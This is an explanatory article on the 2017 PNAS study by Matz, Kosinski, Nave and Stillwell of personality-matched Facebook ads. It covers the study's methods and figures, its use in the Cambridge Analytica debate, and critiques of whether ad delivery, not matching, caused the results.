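# The 2017 study of personality-matched Facebook ads by Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell

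## What the study did and what it found

Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits from their digital traces and tailoring messages to those traits. In November 2017, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, Michal Kosinski of Stanford, Gideon Nave of the Wharton School and David Stillwell of Cambridge published *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper reported three Facebook advertising campaigns that tried the practice on more than 3.7 million people. Its main finding was that ads matched to their audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than other ads.

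Four months later, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile voters, and the paper became a leading piece of evidence that such profiling can sway large numbers of people. Critics answered that the study's ad campaigns did not assign people to ads at random, and that the percentages it reported describe very small differences. Much of that dispute is about ten rows of advertising figures and how the researchers obtained them.

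### Likes in place of a questionnaire

The study measured personality with the Big Five, the standard model in psychology, which describes a person by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale on which most people fall near the middle, so "introvert" means someone who scores low on extraversion rather than a separate type of person. Matz and colleagues used two of the traits. Extraversion is the extent to which people seek and enjoy company, excitement and stimulation, and openness is the extent to which they prefer novelty over convention.

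Psychologists normally measure these traits with a questionnaire, but an advertiser cannot ask millions of people to fill one in before showing them an ad. The researchers got around this by using data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell owned and that ran from 2007 to 2012. Users took real psychometric tests, including a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, and got their results immediately. The app then encouraged them to give it access to their Facebook profiles. Many agreed, which created a database of millions of people's questionnaire scores and Likes, the pages and topics they had publicly endorsed on Facebook.

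Two earlier findings suggested that such data might help advertisers. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and the computer scientist Thore Graepel showed that a person's Likes predict personality and other private attributes. Their volunteers, roughly 58,000 Americans according to Behavioral Scientist's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, had about 170 Likes each. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in later work a computer model needed 10 Likes to judge someone's traits better than a coworker could, and 70 to do better than a friend.

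The other finding came from the laboratory. In 2012 Jacob Hirsh and colleagues wrote advertisements for a mobile phone to suit different personalities. People liked the phone more and were more willing to buy it when the message suited their own profile. Matz and colleagues thought well of this work but noted that the experiments were small and relied on self-reports in an artificial setting. People can say they would buy a phone without having to buy one. The experiments left open whether a matched message changes what people do when they come across it unprompted and the advertiser has only guessed at their traits.

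### From Likes to audiences

Facebook let advertisers select people by interest but not by personality, so the researchers used interests as a proxy for personality.

The researchers began with a part of the myPersonality data that covered 65,536 Likes. For each Like, they averaged the trait scores of the American users who had chosen it. The extraversion score of "Lady Gaga", for instance, was the mean extraversion of everyone in the sample who had liked Lady Gaga. They expressed all scores in standard deviations from the sample's average, so a Like scored zero on a trait if its fans' average matched the sample's.

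The researchers then dropped any Like with fewer than 400 such users, because the average of a small group is unreliable. They also dropped any Like whose fans stood 0.20 standard deviations or more from the average on one of the other four traits. Without this second filter, an "extraverted" audience might also have been unusually agreeable or anxious, and nobody could have told which trait mattered. The British Psychological Society gives the example of the rapper Shwayze, who passed. Liking him was associated with extraversion and with none of the other traits.

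From the remaining Likes, the researchers selected as "target Likes" the highest- and lowest-scoring ones that Facebook then offered to advertisers as interests. The methods section gives eight for each end of extraversion and ten for each end of openness, although the main text gives only the figure ten. "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid" (a band) indicated extraversion, while "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introversion. "Philosophy" indicated high openness, while "Farm Town" and the singer Uncle Kracker indicated low openness.

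Finally, the researchers entered the target Likes into Facebook's advertising tool. At the time, the tool could combine interests only with "or", so an advertiser could reach people who liked "Making People Laugh" or "Meeting New People" but could not require both. The researchers therefore targeted each person on the basis of a single Like. They never saw data about any individual who received the ads, because Facebook returned only totals for each group.

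The Likes used to target extraverts had an average extraversion score 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, and those used to target introverts averaged 0.20 below it. For openness, the averages were 0.59 above and 0.50 below. Groups this far apart still overlap a great deal. If scores within each group follow a normal curve with the usual spread, a randomly chosen member of the extraverted group would be more extraverted than a randomly chosen member of the introverted group about 70% of the time. The corresponding figure for openness is about 78%. If the groups did not differ, both figures would be 50%.

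The "introverted" audience is better described as slightly less outgoing than average, because its score of −0.20 lies at the edge of the band that the researchers treated as neutral when they filtered on the other traits. The scores also came from American app users between 2007 and 2012, whereas the people who saw the first campaign were British women, so the personality of the actual audience is an inference. The researchers report a validation of the approach in the paper's appendix.

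### Writing the ads

For the first campaign, professional designers made ten ads for a beauty retailer, five aimed at extraverts and five at introverts. They worked from lists of adjectives (active, talkative and enthusiastic for extraverts, quiet and reserved for introverts) and varied both pictures and words. IFLScience's *Advertisers can target potential consumers with just one Facebook like* describes the extraverted version as showing a woman in bold make-up at a party and the introverted one as showing a woman in a dressing gown with natural make-up. Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You’re an Introvert or Extrovert* quotes a line from one extraverted ad, "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)".

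The researchers then asked 38 women, 16 of them postgraduate psychologists, to judge how extraverted each ad seemed. The psychologists placed the two sets 3.5 standard deviations apart and the lay judges 2.1, both very large gaps. The later campaigns had fewer ads, and the differences between them were smaller. Twenty-two Cambridge students saw a gap of 1.3 standard deviations between the two ads in Study 2 and 0.8 between those in Study 3. These checks show that the ads differed in personality as intended, but not that they were equally good as ads, a limitation that matters most for Study 3.

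### The three campaigns

Studies 1 and 2 had the same design. Each used two audiences at opposite ends of one personality trait. Part of each audience saw matched ads, written for its own personality, and another part saw mismatched ads, written for the opposite one. This design helps rule out the possibility that one ad was simply better. A better ad should do better with both audiences, but if personality matters, which ad does better should depend on the audience's personality. Statisticians call this an interaction effect.

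To test for it, Matz and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not):

log(odds of purchase) = b₀ + b₁ × audience + b₂ × ad + b₃ × audience × ad

Here b₁ accounts for one audience being more ready to buy in general, b₂ accounts for one ad being better in general, and b₃ is the interaction. The authors also gave a simpler figure, the odds ratio comparing everyone who saw a matched ad with everyone who saw a mismatched one. Clicks and purchases are so rare in these data that the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two rates, so an odds ratio of 1.5 means about 1.5 times as many clicks or purchases per person reached.

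The table lists the counts from Matz and colleagues for all ten conditions, regrouped by audience. Reach is the number of people shown an ad. A conversion is the outcome the advertiser wants, a purchase in Study 1 and an app install in Studies 2 and 3. Both rates are shares of reach.

| Study | Audience | Ad | Reach | Clicks | Click rate | Conversions | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
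| 1 | Introverted | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 0.35% | 121 | 0.016% |
| 1 | Introverted | Extraverted (mismatched) | 762,218 | 2,710 | 0.36% | 62 | 0.008% |
| 1 | Extraverted | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 0.32% | 117 | 0.014% |
| 1 | Extraverted | Introverted (mismatched) | 791,270 | 2,426 | 0.31% | 90 | 0.011% |
| 2 | High openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 427 | 1.46% | 140 | 0.48% |
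| 2 | High openness | Low openness (mismatched) | 27,763 | 295 | 1.06% | 149 | 0.54% |
| 2 | Low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 296 | 1.63% | 174 | 0.96% |
| 2 | Low openness | High openness (mismatched) | 8,926 | 112 | 1.25% | 37 | 0.41% |
| 3 | Players of similar games | Tailored to introverts | 209,480 | 1,537 | 0.73% | 784 | 0.37% |
| 3 | Players of similar games | Company's standard ad | 324,770 | 1,830 | 0.56% | 1,053 | 0.32% |

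#### Study 1: beauty products

The first campaign ran for seven days and targeted women in the UK aged 18 to 40. It reached 3,129,993 of them, drew 10,346 clicks and led to 390 purchases. People who saw matched ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw mismatched ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.90. The interaction was significant (b₃ = 0.90, p < 0.001) and remained so after controlling for age.

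Most of the effect came from the introverted audience. Its two halves were almost exactly the same size, and the half that saw introverted ads made 121 purchases against 62 in the other, a ratio of 1.95. In the extraverted audience, the matched ads led to 117 purchases and the mismatched ones to 90. After adjusting for slightly different reach, the ratio is 1.26, and a simple test of the two rates gives p of about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.46, whose natural logarithm is the reported interaction of 0.90. The introverted audience's Likes were nearer to average, so its stronger response is a little awkward for the theory, though with so few purchases the difference between the two ratios could easily be larger or smaller in a second run.

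Still, matched ads drew more purchases than mismatched ones in both audiences, which a generally better ad could not achieve by itself. Matched ads also cost less per purchase. Each purchase by the introverted audience cost £7.80 in advertising with matched ads and £15.93 with mismatched ones. For the extraverted audience, the costs were £8.32 and £10.41. Multiplying the cost per purchase by the number of purchases gives a budget of between about £940 and £990 for every condition, so spending was similar across them.

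Matching had no effect on clicks (odds ratio 1.00), so the whole difference in sales arose after the click. Some press reports were wrong about this. Entrepreneur reported that introverts were more likely to click on the introverted ads, but they clicked on them slightly less often, 2,637 times against 2,710.

#### Study 2: a crossword app

The second campaign targeted people by openness instead of extraversion and measured app installs instead of sales. For twelve days it advertised a crossword app to people in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and the Audience Network, which places Facebook ads in other companies' apps. One ad was designed for people high in openness and one for people low in it. Only people on a wireless connection saw the ads, because that makes it easier to install an app. The campaign reached 84,176 people, far fewer than the first. Of these, 1,130 clicked and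 500 installed the app, a far larger share than clicked or bought in the first campaign.

This time, matching was associated with more clicks (odds ratio 1.38) and more installs (1.31). Both interactions were significant and held when Matz and colleagues controlled for age and gender. The click result is the clearest in the paper, because each audience clicked more often on the ad matched to it, by a similar margin.

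Matching clearly increased installs only in the low-openness audience, which was about 2.3 times as likely to install the app after the matched ad. The high-openness audience installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad, 0.54% against 0.48%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.325). Matz and colleagues say that the low-openness audience drove the result. The low-openness ad had the higher install rate in both audiences, so on these figures an advertiser could have shown it to everybody without losing installs or needing to know anyone's personality. The interaction is still significant because it measures only whether the gap between the two ads differs from one audience to the other, and the gap was wide in one audience and practically absent in the other.

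The groups were also uneven in size. The high-openness ad reached only 8,926 people in the low-openness audience and led to 37 installs. The matched ad looks so strong in that audience because it is compared with the install rate from this small group. The cost figures imply spending of about $100 on that condition and between $240 and $320 on each of the others.

#### Study 3: a bubble-shooter game

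The third campaign used a company's existing audience. The maker of a bubble-shooter game already advertised to Facebook users connected with similar games, such as *FarmVille*, and for this campaign it targeted American women aged 35 and over. Matz and colleagues looked up the games on the company's list in the myPersonality data and found that the games' fans had an average extraversion score of −0.25. They called this audience highly introverted, although its score was only a quarter of a standard deviation below average.

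The researchers then had copywriters produce a text for introverts and ran it against the company's standard text, with the same picture. The standard text began "Ready? FIRE!" and advertised intense action. The new one read, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" Over seven days the two ads reached 534,250 people and led to 1,837 installs. The tailored text did better on clicks (odds ratio 1.30) and installs (1.15), and each install cost $2.91, compared with $3.21 for the standard text. The accepted manuscript gives 3,173 clicks in its text, but the two conditions in its table add up to 3,367, and only the table's counts reproduce the ratio of 1.30.

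Study 3 had a single audience, so it could not test for an interaction between ad text and personality. The tailored text may have done better because it suited introverts, or because tired women of any temperament would rather wind down than play a shooting game. The authors acknowledge this problem and conclude from further analyses in their appendix that the effect is "not exclusively" a matter of general appeal, which leaves open that some of it may be. The study is good evidence that marketers can improve their copy by thinking about who their customers are, but weaker evidence that matching the copy to personality was the reason it did better.

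The two headline percentages come from different campaigns. "Up to 40% more clicks" comes from the crossword app's ratio of 1.38, and "up to 50% more purchases" comes from the beauty retailer's ratio of 1.54. Clicks did not change in the beauty campaign. The published PNAS abstract of *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* gives the reach as over 3.5 million. The three campaigns reached 3,748,419 people in total, more than four-fifths of them in Study 1.

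### The limits that the authors named

Matz and colleagues tested two of the five personality traits, extraversion and openness, partly because both are strongly associated with Facebook Likes. They left open whether other characteristics would work better, such as the need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

The researchers also compared extremes, using a narrow set of Likes from the two ends of each scale. Further analyses in the appendix suggested that less extreme Likes can still be used to target an audience by personality, but that leaves open whether matched ads work on people in the middle. The effect might shrink steadily towards the centre of the scale or vanish at some point before it, and the researchers called for studies to find out which. Most people are near the middle, so how much of a population the method could reach depends on the answer.

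The link between a Like and a personality trait can change over time. The researchers suggested that liking *Game of Thrones* may have indicated introversion when the series began in 2011, but come to mean much less once the series became widely popular. They expected Likes with an obvious link to a trait to stay informative longer, and thought it unlikely that "socializing" would ever stop indicating extraversion. By that reasoning, "Stargate" and "Uncle Kracker" would become unreliable sooner than "Making People Laugh", and an advertiser would have to keep checking them against new questionnaires. People also tend to describe themselves in a flattering light on questionnaires, and any method that learns personality from their answers will reproduce that bias.

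## The authors' case and its use in the Cambridge Analytica debate

The study's main strength is that Matz and colleagues observed what millions of people did instead of asking volunteers what they thought of an ad. The people who saw the ads did not know about the experiment, so they could not try to please the researchers. Matched or tailored ads also led to more purchases or installs in all three campaigns, and a result that recurs across different products, two countries and two personality traits is less likely to be a quirk of one product, country or trait.

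The authors also called their findings a conservative estimate of what psychological targeting could do. They had guessed each person's personality from a single Like. An advertiser with someone's full online history could guess better, and better guesses should put the right ad in front of more people. This is reasonable, but the study used extreme Likes, which raise the estimate because matching has the largest effect there. Critics also dispute that matching caused the difference at all, and if it didn't, the estimate isn't conservative.

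### The policy argument

The researchers saw only group totals, so they could not identify the people in their audiences or ask for their consent. Matz and colleagues concluded that no privacy measure then in force or under discussion dealt with this kind of targeting. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe had concentrated on making companies explain how they gather data and on letting people opt out of tracking. Such rules do little when an advertiser gathers no data about anyone but can still pick out an audience by a trait that many people consider private.

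They also described how a company could use this knowledge about groups to learn about individuals. It could advertise a link to a product or questionnaire only to people with a Like that indicates introversion, and anyone who followed the link would unknowingly reveal the trait.

The company would not learn much from a single Like, though. Given the usual spread of scores, about 58% of the beauty campaign's introverted audience, which averaged −0.20, would be less extraverted than average, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. About 71% of the extraverted audience would be more extraverted than average. A company would need to combine many such hints to know much about one person.

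The authors thought that the technique could do good as well as harm. A health service could offer professional advice or self-help literature to highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression. An online casino could aim its ads at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. Matz (2018), in *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations*, added that ads could encourage saving by inviting extraverts to imagine a holiday with friends and introverts to imagine a more comfortable home. The three campaigns tested none of these uses, but for health messages the authors could cite earlier research in which tailoring changed the behaviour of patients and people at risk.

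### How the paper entered the political debate

When the paper appeared online on 13 November 2017, journalists had already reported that one of the 2016 US presidential campaigns had used psychological profiles of millions of Americans to keep some of them from voting. Matz and colleagues cited this story as an example of how someone could abuse the technique, but wrote that the story's accuracy was uncertain. Matz repeated the caution in January 2018, while insisting that psychological mass persuasion "isn't science fiction".

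Some readers had drawn political conclusions before the scandal. In *Digital mass persuasion via psychological targeting*, a December blog post introducing the study's abstract, Deric Bownds (2017) wrote that "we're heading full-tilt towards a plutocracy" that would use such technologies to manipulate the masses.

In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer reported on Cambridge Analytica. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cambridge Analytica Scandal Casts Spotlight on Psychographics* recounts that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, had collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also gathered data about their Facebook friends without the friends' permission. Kogan had reportedly told Facebook that the data were for research. Cambridge Analytica was accused of using them to build personality profiles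 of voters and target messages for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data about as many as 87 million people. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged a "breach of trust" between Facebook and its users by 22 March, when Sutton (2018), in *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?*, tried to make sense of the affair for British psychologists.

Matz and colleagues did not carry out their study for Cambridge Analytica, and they declared that nobody had paid them for working on the campaigns. People understandably connected the two. Kosinski had been deputy director of Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre until 2014, and Kogan's app combined a personality quiz with Likes, much as myPersonality had done. Kosinski said he had rejected Kogan's invitation to make money from the myPersonality research.

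In April Stanford's business school asked Kosinski whether psychological targeting works as digital propaganda. He said yes, and Andrews (2018), in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*, quotes him as saying that the new study confirmed it to be "not only possible but effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". Kosinski described most of his studies as warnings. He thought it probably impossible to prohibit the practice in politics and compared it to fire, which people can't ban but can guard against. In a 2017 interview that the Association for Psychological Science quotes, he objected to algorithms that work out people's intimate traits without their knowledge. He did not object to personalised political messages as such.

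The Association left open whether Cambridge Analytica had influenced the election. It asked more broadly whether anyone can use people's online activity to sway their behaviour, and cited the PNAS study as evidence that they can. In its summary, it described the researchers as gauging individuals' personalities from millions of users' Likes, which makes the study sound more like Cambridge Analytica's reported methods than it was. In the same article, Kogan says that his data were good for describing the personality of New Yorkers in general but poor for describing any one of them.

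Articles for the public also left out some of the figures' qualifications. Matz's January article credits the beauty campaign with both the 40% rise in clicks and the nearly 50% rise in purchases, although clicks in that campaign did not change. *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, written for Scientific American by the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, omits "up to" and presents both figures as the result across all three studies.

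### Matz's later position

In 2025 Matz published *Mindmasters*, a book about psychological targeting. Interviewed about it on the Behavioral Design Podcast (*Psychological Targeting & AI with Sandra Matz*, 2025), she said that whether Cambridge Analytica swung the 2016 election had never been the question for her, because the technology exists and someone else will use it if that company did not. She thinks personalised ads could sway undecided people or encourage some to stay at home, which might matter when the margin is small. She does not consider the technology a "magical warfare tool" or expect a few such ads to turn a committed Clinton supporter into a Trump voter.

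She has also gone further than the 2017 paper in proposing remedies. In *Psychological Targeting*, Matz (2023) argued that nobody has time to police their own data, and proposed data co-operatives legally bound to act in their members' interest. Interviewed by Cox (2025) for *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*, she called it "an illusion" that users can manage the burden alone. She wants privacy to be the default and favours federated learning, in which a company trains its AI model on people's phones without collecting their raw data.

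Such measures would limit what companies collect, but they would not necessarily stop an advertiser who, like the researchers, collects nothing about individuals.

### The case against Cambridge Analytica's claims

Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, had studied campaign databases for years when he testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2018. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), he separated mobilisation (getting likely supporters to vote) from persuasion (changing people's minds). He accepted that Facebook data could help with mobilisation, for instance in states that do not record voters' party affiliation. He thought persuasion was harder, because someone who is open to a message today may not be tomorrow, and because the secret ballot means a campaign rarely learns whether its message worked.

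Hersh also criticized a 2016 presentation by Alexander Nix, then Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, about the company's work for Senator Ted Cruz. Nix described identifying likely voters whose preference the campaign did not know, narrowing them down to those who cared about gun rights, and writing a message for their predicted personality. Hersh objected that not knowing how people will vote is very different from knowing that they are persuadable.

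Hersh also doubted the personality predictions. Models that campaigns use to predict which voters are black or Hispanic are wrong 25 to 30% of the time, and he expected personality to be much harder to predict. Errors can hurt a candidate. In experiments he ran with Brian Schaffner, voters penalised candidates for messages meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains from messages that reached the right one. Hersh knew of no published experiment showing that the company's strategies worked. He stressed that his scepticism came with "a high degree of uncertainty" and asked for independent researchers to get access to Facebook's data.

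People who had dealt with the company were harsher. Chris Wilson, who worked on the Cruz campaign, told The Nation in *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica* that the company marketed psychographic targeting more aggressively than others did and didn't substantiate its claims. Brittany Kaiser, a former employee, said of how the company matched messages to voters, "it's guesswork. It's not science." Briant reported this remark to the British Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*.

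Journalists also questioned the research behind the company's pitch. Boing Boing's *On the junk science and excellent PR of Cambridge Analytica* cites Elizabeth Gibney's 2018 report in *Nature* on the "scant science" of psychographics. It adds that advocates quote relative effects when the absolute effects would look modest.

The most detailed evidence about what Cambridge Analytica did comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which examined 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company and its parent, SCL, had mostly used well-known methods and freely available software. Cambridge Analytica had matched Kogan's data on about 30 million US voters to its existing files and produced scores for personality, partisanship and other characteristics.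 The models had some success with the people whose data had been used to train them, but their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

The Commissioner suspected that the company had used some of this material in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in a particular part of a campaign. Lucas (2020), a former MP, went further in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, writing that the Commissioner had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained data to support Trump. The Commissioner also found that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond early enquiries involving data from the party UKIP.

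Neither Hersh's testimony nor the Commissioner's letter mentions the PNAS study. Both concern what Cambridge Analytica could do and did, and the Commissioner did not measure whether the company's ads changed any votes. Both are therefore strong evidence against the company's boasts, but only indirect evidence against Kosinski's claim that the technique can work.

### From buying cosmetics to casting a vote

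Applying the study to elections means assuming that voters respond to matched ads as shoppers do, that the effect lasts until they vote, that a consultancy can match ads as well as the researchers did, and that the ads win enough extra votes to matter. Some of these assumptions have better evidence than others.

Matz and colleagues chose consumer products because they were ethically uncontroversial, so the study contains no evidence about voting. Van der Linden, who otherwise takes its results at face value, warns that "online shopping is not the same thing as voting" and that political opinions are much harder to change. A woman who sees an ad for a beauty retailer may have no opinion of the shop, while many voters have supported the same party for years. There is some evidence from politics. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella,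 Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that personality-matched political ads remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about them. But those experiments compared how persuasive messages were and did not observe votes.

The study does not show how long an effect lasts. The campaigns lasted twelve days at most, and people can buy a product or install an app within minutes of seeing an ad. A voter may have to wait weeks to vote and see opposing ads in the meantime, and Hersh told the Senate that persuasion fades quickly. This is a serious problem for the idea that matched ads slowly change people's political views. It matters less for an ad that appears just before the election and only has to get someone to vote or stay at home.

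Cambridge Analytica's method also differed from the researchers' in ways that could have made its ads more or less effective. The company had far more data on each person than the single Like used in the study, which by the researchers' own reasoning should have helped. But the researchers could target only people whose Likes were clearly linked to one trait, whereas the company tried to score some 30 million voters, most of whom would have been near the middle of any personality scale. The researchers also had judges check that their ads conveyed the intended personality, while Kaiser called the company's choice of messages guesswork. There is good evidence about how the company built its profiles, but none that its matched ads worked as well as those in the study.

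In an election, a ratio of 1.5 could apply only to the few voters whom an ad wins over, so it does not mean that a candidate would get 50% more votes. Most voters already support one side or the other, whereas hardly anyone in the beauty campaign bought anything. Suppose that a mismatched ad wins over one viewer in 10,000 and a matched ad wins over 1.5 times as many. Showing 30 million voters the matched ad instead of the mismatched one would then gain 1,500 votes. If the mismatched ad wins over one in 1,000, the gain is 15,000. For comparison, Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 by about 77,000 votes, by van der Linden's count.

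Van der Linden cites a Facebook experiment on 61 million people as evidence that small effects can add up. Messages encouraging people to vote had an effect of about 0.39% and, by his account, produced 282,000 extra votes, with more of the effect spreading between users than coming directly from the messages. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook can change turnout on a large scale, but it does not show what personality matching would add, because the messages were not matched to personality. Boing Boing also observed that in an election as close as that of 2016, anything else that shifted a few votes could equally be said to have decided the result.

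## Whether the matching caused the difference

In May 2018 PNAS published a letter titled *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. A study has internal validity if its design supports the causal conclusion drawn from it. Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018) questioned whether matched ads sold more because they matched their audience, which the debate over Cambridge Analytica had mostly taken for granted. They argued that Facebook had not assigned people to ads at random, so the groups in the study may have contained different kinds of people. They added that one person could have seen several versions of an ad, and that Facebook shows each ad to the people it expects to respond.

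Dean Eckles, the letter's first author, had once worked at Facebook, and he and his coauthors declared ties to the company. That is a reason for some care, since Facebook had an interest in the conclusion that its ads do not manipulate people. But the objection is about how the ad system works, and researchers outside the company have since confirmed it in their own test.

Random assignment means letting chance decide who sees which ad. With hundreds of thousands of people in each group, it would make the groups nearly identical in age, income, shopping habits and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in purchases too large to be due to chance could then come only from the ads. Matz and colleagues called their campaigns field experiments and described the first as "between-subjects", meaning each person sees only one version. They chose the audiences and commissioned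 the ads, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw which ad.

The complaint about people seeing several versions is less serious than the one about unequal groups. The paper's total reach for the beauty campaign is the sum of its four groups, so a woman who saw both the introverted and the extraverted ad would count twice. If she then bought something, one ad would get the credit for a sale that both may have influenced. Such overlap would more often obscure a difference between two ads than create one, whereas unequal groups can produce a difference even when the ads have no effect.

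### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

When Facebook has space to show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that Meta, Facebook's owner, combines each bid with an estimate of the ad's relevance, so the highest bid does not necessarily win. Machine-learning models predict how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, and how good the person will think the ad is. Two ads with the same budget and chosen audience can therefore win auctions for different people.

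Researchers use the term "divergent delivery" for this process, in which an ad platform's algorithm tends to show different ads to different kinds of people, even within one chosen audience. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, credit the name to a 2023 article by Garrett Johnson, one of the letter's three authors. The advertiser cannot see the process because the platform reports only totals for broad groups, such as men and women, but bases its predictions on much more detailed information that it does not share.

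An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose an audience contains frequent buyers, who purchase at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and rare buyers, who purchase at 5 per 100,000. The ads don't affect either group's purchase rate. The matched ad happens to reach two frequent buyers for each rare one, while the mismatched ad reaches two rare buyers for each frequent one.

| Ad | Frequent buyers reached | Rare buyers reached | Purchases | Rate per 100,000 |
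|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 200,000 | 100,000 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 15 |
| Mismatched | 100,000 | 200,000 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 |

In the example, the matched ad appears to sell 1.5 times as much, about the same ratio as in the beauty campaign, although nobody bought anything because of an ad.

Braun and Schwartz measure divergent delivery with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a viewer of one ad belongs to a given type, divided by the same odds for the other ad. A ratio of 1 means that both ads reached the same mix of types. In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for the matched ad and 1 to 2 for the mismatched one, which gives a ratio of 4. A reader might doubt that two ads for the same shop would reach such different audiences.

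A smaller imbalance is enough if fewer people make most of the purchases. Suppose instead that frequent buyers purchase at a rate of 100 per 100,000 and rare buyers at 1 per 100,000, and that frequent buyers make up 16% of the people who see the matched ad and 10% of those who see the mismatched one. The odds ratio is then only 1.7, but the purchase rates are 16.8 and 10.9 per 100,000, a ratio of 1.54, the same as in the beauty campaign. Only about one in 8,000 of the women reached in that campaign bought anything, so a modest difference in how many frequent buyers saw each ad could have had a large effect on the result, but it is not known whether there was such a difference.

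### The authors' reply

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that optimization algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but considered it "highly unlikely" that the algorithms explained their own results. They gave three reasons. Their estimates held after they controlled for age and gender. Their finding was an interaction, and there was no evident reason for the algorithm to favour matched ads in both audiences. A further replication was consistent with the original results.

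The argument based on statistical controls is the weakest of these. Controls would matter if Facebook had shown one ad to older people and the other to younger ones. But the beauty campaign targeted only women aged 18 to 40, so gender could not vary and age could vary only within a limited range. The algorithm can also show different ads to two women of the same age based on what they click on and like, and controls can't correct for such differences unless the researcher has measured them. Braun and Schwartz point out that groups can be balanced on demographics and still differ in the hidden characteristics that drive delivery.

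The interaction is a much better argument that the matching caused the difference. If Facebook had shown the introverted ad to keener buyers to the same degree in both audiences, that ad would have seemed better overall, but there would have been no interaction. To produce the beauty campaign's result without any effect of matching, Facebook would have had to show the introverted ad to the keener buyers among introverts and the extraverted ad to the keener buyers among extraverts.

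The algorithm could put the matched ad ahead in both audiences without favoring matches. Suppose it shows the party ad mainly to women who look at many party photographs, whichever audience they are in. If those women are the most likely to buy in the extraverted audience but the least likely in the introverted one, the matched ad will do better in both. This takes a coincidence, because the link between looking at party photographs and buying cosmetics has to reverse from one audience to the other. Such a reversal is possible, since the researchers selected the two audiences through quite different Likes, but this explanation requires more assumptions than an ordinary imbalance does.

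Luck early in a campaign is a simpler explanation. If the algorithm learns from the first few responses to an ad, a couple of early purchases could steer the rest of that ad's budget towards people who resemble those buyers. Each combination of ad and audience would then reach a different mix of people, for reasons unrelated to personality. This imbalance would be as likely to favour mismatched ads as matched ones, but in any single campaign it could favour matched ads in both audiences. The study's significance tests don't account for this because they treat each person reached as an independent observation, although a campaign with four groups has only four delivery histories to compare.

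Divergent delivery could also have hidden part of a real effect. If the algorithm predicted who would enjoy the party ad, it would have shown that ad to the most outgoing members of the introverted audience. The "mismatched" ad would then have suited its viewers better than the researchers intended, and the true benefit of matching would be larger than the study's estimate. Braun and Schwartz find that delivery can distort the size of a difference between ads and even reverse it. The letter's objection therefore makes the estimate uncertain but doesn't show that it is too high.

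The argument from the interaction also supports some of the paper's results better than others. It applies best to purchases in the beauty campaign and clicks in the crossword campaign, where matched ads did better in both audiences (although the purchase gap among extraverts could have been due to chance). For installs of the crossword app, the low-openness ad did better in both audiences, so an imbalance in the low-openness audience alone could account for the interaction. The argument doesn't apply to the bubble-shooter campaign, which had only one audience. In the second invented example, raising the share of frequent buyers from 10% to just under 12% would be enough to produce that campaign's install ratio of 1.15.

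Replication helps rule out some of these possibilities. Imbalances that arise from early luck should not keep favouring matched ads, so each new campaign that agrees with the first makes luck less plausible. But if Facebook's delivery method is biased in how it shows a certain kind of ad to a certain kind of audience, a new campaign using the same method would repeat the bias. Only a replication that removed the bias could rule it out.

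### The uneven groups in the crossword campaign

In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, the matched ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad only 8,926. If each of these 27,136 people had been equally likely to see either ad, a split this uneven would be practically impossible.

The difference in reach does not show that the two groups contained different kinds of people. The campaign apparently spent more than twice as much on the matched ad, and more money reaches more people. The counts fit two explanations for the unequal spending. If the researchers set unequal budgets themselves, the groups could differ in size and still have the same make-up. If Facebook's software shifted money towards the ad that was doing better, the uneven reach would result directly from the optimization that the letter warned about.

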